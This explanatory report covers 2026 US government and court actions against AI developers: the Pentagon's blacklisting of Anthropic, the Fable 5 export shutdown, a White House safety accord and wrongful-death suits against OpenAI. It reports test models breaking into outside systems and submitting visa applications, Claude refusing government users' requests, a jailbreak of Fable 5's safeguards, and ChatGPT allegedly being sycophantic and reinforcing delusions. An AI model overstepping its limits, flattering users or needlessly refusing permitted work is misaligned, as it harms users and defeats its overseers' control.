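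The timing is weaker evidence than it appears, because Amodei publicly refused a day before the deadline, and his refusal alone could explain why Hegseth acted when he did. But the refusal can't explain how far the government went. A housing finance agency stopped using Claude, even though its work doesn't involve autonomous weapons. Hegseth also announced in a post that contractors were barred from dealing with Anthropic, even on civilian projects. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority for that order.

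Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but not on what the First Amendment means. She still required some evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its product. She thought the older law covered covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She was also troubled by how far deference might go, and asked at a hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

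The Pentagon also broke its own procedures. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress were supposed to discuss less drastic measures and did not. Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let the company respond before acting, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about switching Claude off remotely.

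Continued dealings with Anthropic greatly weakened the government's case. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic offered agencies Mythos for cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin found this inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the military's worry about dependence, since the more the military needs Anthropic's products, the more leverage the company has.

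Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation cancelled. She rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and repeated that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit in early September that Lin's decision did not undo the other designation, because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The court upheld that designation 2-1 on 25 September.

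Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing things that government users asked for. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed.

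The majority saw no free speech violation. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority also thought the process was fair, because the Pentagon had promptly explained the decision and let Anthropic contest it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, Joe Biden appointed Lin, and George H.W. Bush appointed Henderson, so the judges did not split strictly by party.

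The two decisions are partly compatible. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The D.C. Circuit also did not have to uphold a ban covering housing officials or contractors' civilian work. But the courts disagree about the government's motive and interpret the same events differently. Lin noted that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how Claude was used in the operation in question. The D.C. Circuit majority treated such episodes as reasons to doubt the product.

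Under the majority's reading, a defence secretary could make a similar case against any major AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The technology trade group CCIA objects to the uncertainty this creates in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

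The full court had apparently not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but a dissent and a conflicting decision in California do make a rehearing more likely.

### OpenAI's agreement

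OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. It accepted that the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, a principle Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

In the contract language OpenAI published, the limit on weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI said the contract would hold the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if they later changed. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own technical safeguards and involve security-cleared staff. Within days, after criticism, it added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

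In a memo that soon leaked, Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's place. The two companies wanted similar limits and differed mainly over whether a supplier could impose any that went beyond existing law.

OpenAI's deal also weakens the technical case against Anthropic. If OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud, it probably has more practical ability to interfere with its model than Anthropic had with Claude, which Anthropic could not monitor. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from a company that acknowledged the Pentagon's right to decide on lawful uses, which suggests it cared more about who made that decision than about whether a supplier could change the product.

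### Buying power as regulation

Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause works much like a regulation. It applies to every developer that wants to sell AI to the Pentagon, but Congress did not vote on it. It is milder than a law because a developer can avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon, at least if the government responds only by buying elsewhere.

The designation made refusal much more expensive. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026, which is at least 20 times as much. Most of the leverage therefore came from other customers' fear of losing government business. More than 100 of them contacted Anthropic with questions about the government's actions.

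This is why the scope of a ban matters a great deal. Under Hegseth's post, for example, an engineering firm that designs parts for both fighter jets and airliners would have had to stop using Claude altogether or give up its military contracts. Under the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, the firm can still use Claude for the airliners.

Anthropic remains free to set conditions of use, and could afford to keep them. It completed a record stock-market listing less than two months after losing in the D.C. Circuit. A small developer that sold mostly to the military would have had to give in or risk going out of business. Other suppliers may become more careful about what they say. A contracting-industry source said in April that companies feared losing work over their "past corporate decisions or public stances", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain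 risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

The Pentagon could have protected itself less drastically by ending its reliance on one company. Michael said in May that it had been "single-threaded" on Anthropic and would never again depend on a single model. With several suppliers, it can replace one whose terms it dislikes without calling that company a threat to the country. Integrating a model into classified systems takes time, but the six-month phase-out already allowed for that. The government also has stronger tools than procurement, such as the export control directive behind the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models.

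Competition also limits what a principled supplier can achieve. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being used for mass surveillance or in weapons that fire without a human decision, but the Pentagon had a replacement the same day. If the public wants to forbid these uses of AI, Congress would have to pass a law that binds the military whichever company supplies the model.

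## The Fable 5 shutdown and the White House accord

The Pentagon's ban kept Claude out of military contracts, but Anthropic could still sell it to everyone else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from all foreign nationals. The company had no quick way to tell who was foreign, so it switched the models off for every customer. The department lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic agreed to conditions. Since then the Trump administration has influenced at least one other company's release and obtained safety promises from six companies without a new law.

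### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block answers in dangerous areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and only organisations vetted by Anthropic can use it. Both belong to the same class as Mythos, the model whose hacking ability alarmed the administration in April.

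The government had a chance to examine the model before launch. Quartz reports, citing Anthropic, that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of a model's safeguards, though InfoQ notes that the British institute had made some progress towards one. A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the company told the government about the planned release several times and nobody objected.

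The table lists the main events that followed, in US Eastern time. Willison timed the end of access with a script that sent the model a greeting every minute (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

| When | What happened | Whose account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have found a jailbreak; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning | Axios' sources |
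| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An administration official |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export control directive arrives | Anthropic |
| 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering | Willison |
| Tuesday 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | Both sides |
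| Wednesday 1 July | Customers start to get Fable 5 back | Anthropic |

### Where the accounts conflict

The two sides describe Friday morning differently. The administration's official recalls long talks in which Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic's source describes a sudden call with a deadline and no explanation beyond a "national security threat". Both accounts could be accurate, since the call came after the talks, but then Anthropic had more warning than its source implied.

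They disagree more seriously about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to Axios' sources, Amazon's report showed that its researchers could access some Mythos abilities that threatened national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the affair a misunderstanding. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that "this would have never happened" if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

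Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, has given the closest thing to an independent opinion. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had got help that people defending their own systems need every day. Anthropic had chosen to give her the report, but nobody has publicly offered a comparable expert opinion on the other side. Officials may also have known something that was not in the report. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a concern that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the flaw, though only anonymous sources support this.

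Much of the disagreement is about how to measure the risk. Anthropic looked at what this jailbreak had produced, which was not much. Officials seem to have worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely, and one told Axios that no other company's model met the bar Mythos had set. Their worry was reasonable, since Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The government did not explain where it would draw the line.

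### Why Amazon's part is hard to explain

Amazon owns about 15% of Anthropic, rents it computing power and sold Fable 5 through its own cloud from the first day. The shutdown therefore cost Amazon sales and could have lowered the value of its stake. Amazon also develops competing models, but a brief setback for a rival seems unlikely to have been worth that much to it. Its security staff may have thought the flaw was serious. The company may also have feared being blamed if attackers used a model it sold.

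Amazon has not explained its actions. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, which could mean that officials asked first, but Axios' sources say that Amazon made the call. In either case, a shareholder with no vote for Anthropic's board helped remove the company's main product within a day. Amazon's influence came from its technical knowledge and access to officials, which Anthropic's share structure does not limit.

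### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, US export law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country. The directive applied the same idea. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

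The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. If it had relied on users to declare their nationality, one wrong answer could have put it in breach, so the only safe course was to cut off everyone.

Business customers had a similar problem. Suppose a nurse on a work visa uses an Ohio hospital's scheduling program, which sends its data to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm's guide for such customers, warns that this indirect use can also count as a deemed export. The firm calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

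As a safety measure, the shutdown was partly accidental, because a developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans, including American criminals. The directive also left Anthropic's American staff free to use the model inside the company, so it would have done little about a model that was dangerous to use in research. If developers start to verify nationality, the government will lose much of its power to take a model off the domestic market this way.

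### What review Anthropic could have sought

Anthropic had fewer ways to fight this order than it had to fight the Pentagon's designation. The government cited only "national security authorities", but Commerce Department orders of this kind normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies ordinarily use to challenge a federal agency in court. A company can still apply for a licence or appeal to a senior Commerce official, though the order usually stays in force during the appeal. It can also sue on narrower grounds, such as that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress had authorised.

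Anthropic might have had a decent argument on the last point. Fable 5's users receive text while the model stays on a server, so it is debatable whether answering their questions counts as exporting the model. But a lawsuit could have taken months, and customers were moving to other models, so Anthropic complied and negotiated.

It said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The experience probably helps explain why its leaked draft bill relied so heavily on the courts.

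### The terms of the return

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 would go back on sale as soon as possible. The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some trusted partners in cyber defence. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

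The Next Web reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help draw up standards for later models. These conditions are mild. Anthropic already monitored Fable 5 for attacks and kept customers' data for 30 days to do so, and the public terms include no number or test for checking whether it has complied.

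Both sides could claim a gain. Officials had shown that they could shut down a leading model in an afternoon, and Anthropic had its product back without admitting that the safeguards had failed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Some news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competition, but the government has not confirmed this.

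### Whether a new model needs approval

As of early December 2026, no federal law required developers to get approval before releasing a model. The nearest thing to a formal system was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, which CGTN (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for sharing advanced models with the government. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that companies could give security agencies up to 30 days with a model before launch, but that the agencies got no authority to approve or block it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the order but told CGTN that the government needed the power to block releases.

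Ten days later it blocked one anyway. An official then told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its defences. Another person called this a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that "companies will not screw with the White House".

OpenAI's next release is some evidence for that prediction. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) goes further, saying that the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release. Neither report mentions a formal order. It is hard to know how free OpenAI felt to refuse, two or three weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown.

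By early August the White House had drafted more detailed rules for the voluntary tests and invited the main developers to review them. SiliconANGLE reported that the rules might also specify which businesses could use a model before the government had finished testing it. The administration therefore has roughly two tools. It can request early access, which a company can legally decline, and it can issue an export control directive if the company does. Together these can work much like the licence that bills such as Senator Schiff's would require, but without published criteria or a deadline for the government's answer.

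Informal control lets officials act on a new danger without waiting for Congress, and it lets most models reach the public without delay. But it also lets an administration treat its friends more leniently than its enemies. Anthropic was already suing the government when its model went offline. There is no proof that the lawsuit influenced the decision, and OpenAI's release also faced limits, but clear rules would have made it easier to check whether it did.

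### The summer incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems during security tests, and it reported a fourth case in September. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left it connected. Meta disclosed its own incident in August.

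These were accidents, and they caused far less harm than the disasters safety researchers worry about. But they embarrassed companies that had promised to contain their models, and they made the problem easy to explain to voters. Employees added to the pressure with their July statement on pacing AI development. In late September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

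That last report came out on 29 September, the day of the White House accord, so it can't have caused the meeting. The earlier incidents and the election were probably more important. *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, describes local anger about data centres and growing scrutiny of the administration over rogue AI agents, five weeks before the midterms. Amodei and others were also asking for a slower pace. Trump opposed new legislation and did not want to slow the industry down, so he needed another way to respond.

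### The accord of 29 September

Trump responded with a short document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he signed over lunch with industry leaders. Six companies also signed it, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026): Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Brockman signed for OpenAI, and the chief executives signed for the other five. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train models and sell other companies' models, are not on the list.

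The accord sets out four layers of controls. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met officials again and agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, and make sure they do not enter outside systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
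| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire it by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord says that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, and that the companies will take them in any case. But it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

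The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

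### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a follow-up task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The name uses the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the case for blacklisting it.

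One of Anthropic's test models had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Before its first official meeting, the task force told all AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or a "failure to take responsibility", but did not specify a penalty.

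The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force discussed no new laws or rules. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks and jailbreaks. This would fill a gap, because the state laws did not require a report about Hugging Face. But Anthropic would have to report its mistakes to an official who has already used some of its conduct against it, which gives it little encouragement to be frank.

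### What a promise without penalties can do

Suppose a signatory's auditor reports in March 2027 that the company's test environments can still accidentally connect to the internet. A proper fix would delay an important model by two months. The report goes to the board committee, which is supposed to get the problem fixed. If the board releases the model first and repairs the test environments later, the company has arguably broken its promise but faces no fine. Outsiders may never find out, because the accord, unlike the Illinois law, doesn't require the company to publish any of the auditor's report.

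Other laws can give the promise some force if a company lies about it. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman sits on the task force, can act against businesses that deceive consumers. Investors can sue over false statements, and by December every signatory except OpenAI was publicly traded or belonged to a company that was. A company would take a considerable legal risk if it announced an auditor and never hired one, but not if it hired a timid auditor and described the arrangement accurately.

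The government's strongest threat is another directive like the one in June, but that would be far too drastic for most failures. Officials are unlikely to cut off hundreds of millions of people because a board committee met late, and the companies know this. A missed deadline would probably lead to bad publicity and an unpleasant call from the White House.

Even so, the accord may change some behaviour. A company may be more willing to pay for audits if its rivals have promised to do the same. Because the accord sets dates, anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But hiring is the easiest part to check and the least informative about safety. The accord lets each company decide how much its auditor can see and whether to delay a profitable model on the auditor's advice. Nothing in the accord would stop a signatory from dropping a promise, as Anthropic did with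 its pledge to pause.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The administration's informal influence soon extended to research. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them. After the meeting on 3 December, the White House said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters story.

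A weakness that nobody can exploit today may still justify caution, because banks, hospitals and governments need years to replace their encryption, and more research could turn a theoretical flaw into a practical attack before they finish. But a pause at two American companies would not stop others from finding the same flaws, and people can't repair flaws they don't know about. The agency also has mixed interests. It helps protect American communications, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it can benefit from a weakness that few others know about.

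OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement but did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not say in the statement whether they had privately accepted any of the agency's terms. The agency has no general power to stop private research, and nobody has reported a legal order behind this request.

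## Lawsuits by authors, families and public-interest groups

A private plaintiff with a valid claim can force an AI developer to answer in court without a new statute or an official's permission. The National Security Agency, by contrast, could only ask OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research. Authors have sued Anthropic and made it pay for pirated books. Families are suing OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT, and in November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California judge to stop five companies from building more capable models.

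### How a private lawsuit regulates

Damages compensate the plaintiff and give a developer that expects to pay them again a reason to change its behaviour. Most civil cases settle before trial, so the two sides usually negotiate the amount themselves. A settlement pays people sooner than a verdict would, but it sets no precedent.

Before trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Some of this material becomes public even if the plaintiff loses, as Greg Brockman's journal did in Musk's case against OpenAI.

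A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it, and can punish the company if it disobeys. An injunction is the most direct way for a private plaintiff to stop a model, but judges grant one only if money would not be an adequate remedy.

### What Anthropic paid for

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in copyright law for some unlicensed copying, because Anthropic used them to teach Claude to write something different. Scanning printed books that the company had bought was also fair use, he ruled. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, which he held was not fair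 use.

He then let the case go ahead on behalf of a whole class of copyright owners, with a trial due that December. Anthropic had already lost on the pirated library, so the jury would mostly have decided how much it owed. Owners of registered copyrights don't have to prove a financial loss. They can ask for statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With about 482,460 books on the settlement's list, the possible totals were very far apart:

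| Award per book | Total | What it represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $750 | $362 million | The ordinary legal minimum |
| $3,109 | $1.5 billion | The settlement |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | The maximum without wilful infringement |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | The maximum for wilful infringement |

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum damages and 2% of the maximum. It had just raised $13 billion from investors, and an award of $30,000 a book would have exceeded that. The maximum was unlikely, but even a 5% chance of it would have meant an expected loss of $3.6 billion. The authors also had reasons to settle, because Anthropic was asking an appeals court to overturn the class certification and a jury could have awarded close to the minimum.

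The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It covered only past conduct and gave the company no licence for future training. Because Alsup had allowed training on purchased books, the settlement gave other developers a reason to buy their copies. At $30 each, the same books would have cost about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of what Anthropic paid. The settlement therefore made piracy expensive but added little to the cost of training. It equals about 1% of the cash Anthropic now holds.

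Some authors thought $3,000 was too little, especially as many had to share it with a publisher. The journalist John Carreyrou opted out of the settlement and joined other writers in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others over pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies". Authors who sue could receive up to 48 times the settlement's payment per book if they prove wilful infringement, but they could also lose and get nothing.

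Alsup's view of training may not last, because other judges don't have to follow it. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case. But Chhabria said that training on books without permission would often be illegal, because a model could flood the market with competing works. Meta won largely because the authors suing it had not produced evidence of this.

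### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on millions of its articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce some of them almost word for word. OpenAI says the training was fair use and that the Times got those results only by manipulating ChatGPT. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York let the main copyright claims proceed.

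Much of the fight since then has been about evidence. The Times wanted records of ChatGPT's responses to users, to see how often it reproduced journalism. OpenAI objected that this would invade the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Two years after it sued, the Times was still gathering evidence, but it had won access to records that no regulator had publicly obtained from OpenAI.

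The Times also asked the court to order the destruction of models built on its articles. Copyright law allows a court to destroy infringing copies, so a copyright case could in principle remove a model from the market, though a licence fee is much more likely. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year to use its journalism for AI, and a publisher that can get such deals gains more from licensing its work than from having a model destroyed.

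### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They claim wrongful death, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

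They allege in their complaint that OpenAI could detect dangerous conversations, stop them and send them to a human reviewer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI used this kind of technology to block requests for copyrighted material, but not for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical.

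OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards.

Seven more suits in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). Four of the people in those cases had died by suicide. The next month, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025).

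In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve of these cases so that one judge could manage them together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, filed one of the newest. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

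### Whether ChatGPT is a product

The families rely on two main legal theories, negligence and strict product liability. To prove negligence, they must show that OpenAI owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable company would, and so caused the harm. Strict product liability is easier for plaintiffs because a company that sells a defective product is liable even if it was careful.

Suppose a family argues that ChatGPT should end a conversation once a user describes a plan for suicide. In a negligence case, the family would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have built this feature. In a California product liability case, if the family shows that the design helped cause the death, OpenAI may have to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. That would help the family considerably, because OpenAI has the test results and the records of what its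 engineers considered. OpenAI could still reply that cutting off a desperate person might make things worse.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families answer that they object to design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety. Both descriptions partly fit. ChatGPT writes a different answer for each person, as an adviser would, but OpenAI designs one model and distributes it to hundreds of millions of people, which is much more like manufacturing. The negligence claims would remain even if the court accepts OpenAI's argument.

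### Causation and free speech

Even a badly designed chatbot may not be the legal cause of a death. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide or crime unless the defendant could have foreseen it. What OpenAI knew is therefore very important, as two cases about shootings show.

A widow has sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

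That defence is harder to use in the case of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where a shooter attacked a school on 10 February 2026. The victims and their families filed seven suits in April, saying OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). New suits filed in September allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and others responsible for its public relations overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OpenAI disputes this version of its decision, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the case survives, the families' lawyers can demand internal messages that could settle the question.

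But a duty to report would put innocent users' privacy at risk. Many people write violent things to a chatbot without meaning to act on them, and a company that feared liability for every missed threat might send the police a great many of their private conversations.

OpenAI also invokes the First Amendment in the Florida State case. The widow replies that free speech does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. American courts have often refused to hold publishers liable for what people did with a book or film. Unlike a book or film, a chatbot answers one person and can adapt to what that person has just revealed.

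A family sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case. The companies agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

OpenAI has had less success with procedural defences. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal case over the Connecticut killing, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had argued that the case was too similar to the one in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes Seeborg as doubting that the state case would resolve everything. The ruling means OpenAI must defend itself in both courts, but it does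 not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

OpenAI has already changed its product. It published plans for helping users in crisis on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls a month later. The press, state officials and Congress were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit was not the only cause. But the timing suggests that a well-documented complaint can affect a product long before trial.

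### The states borrow the families' arguments

State attorneys general have begun to bring similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, but the states filed them separately, so nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims.

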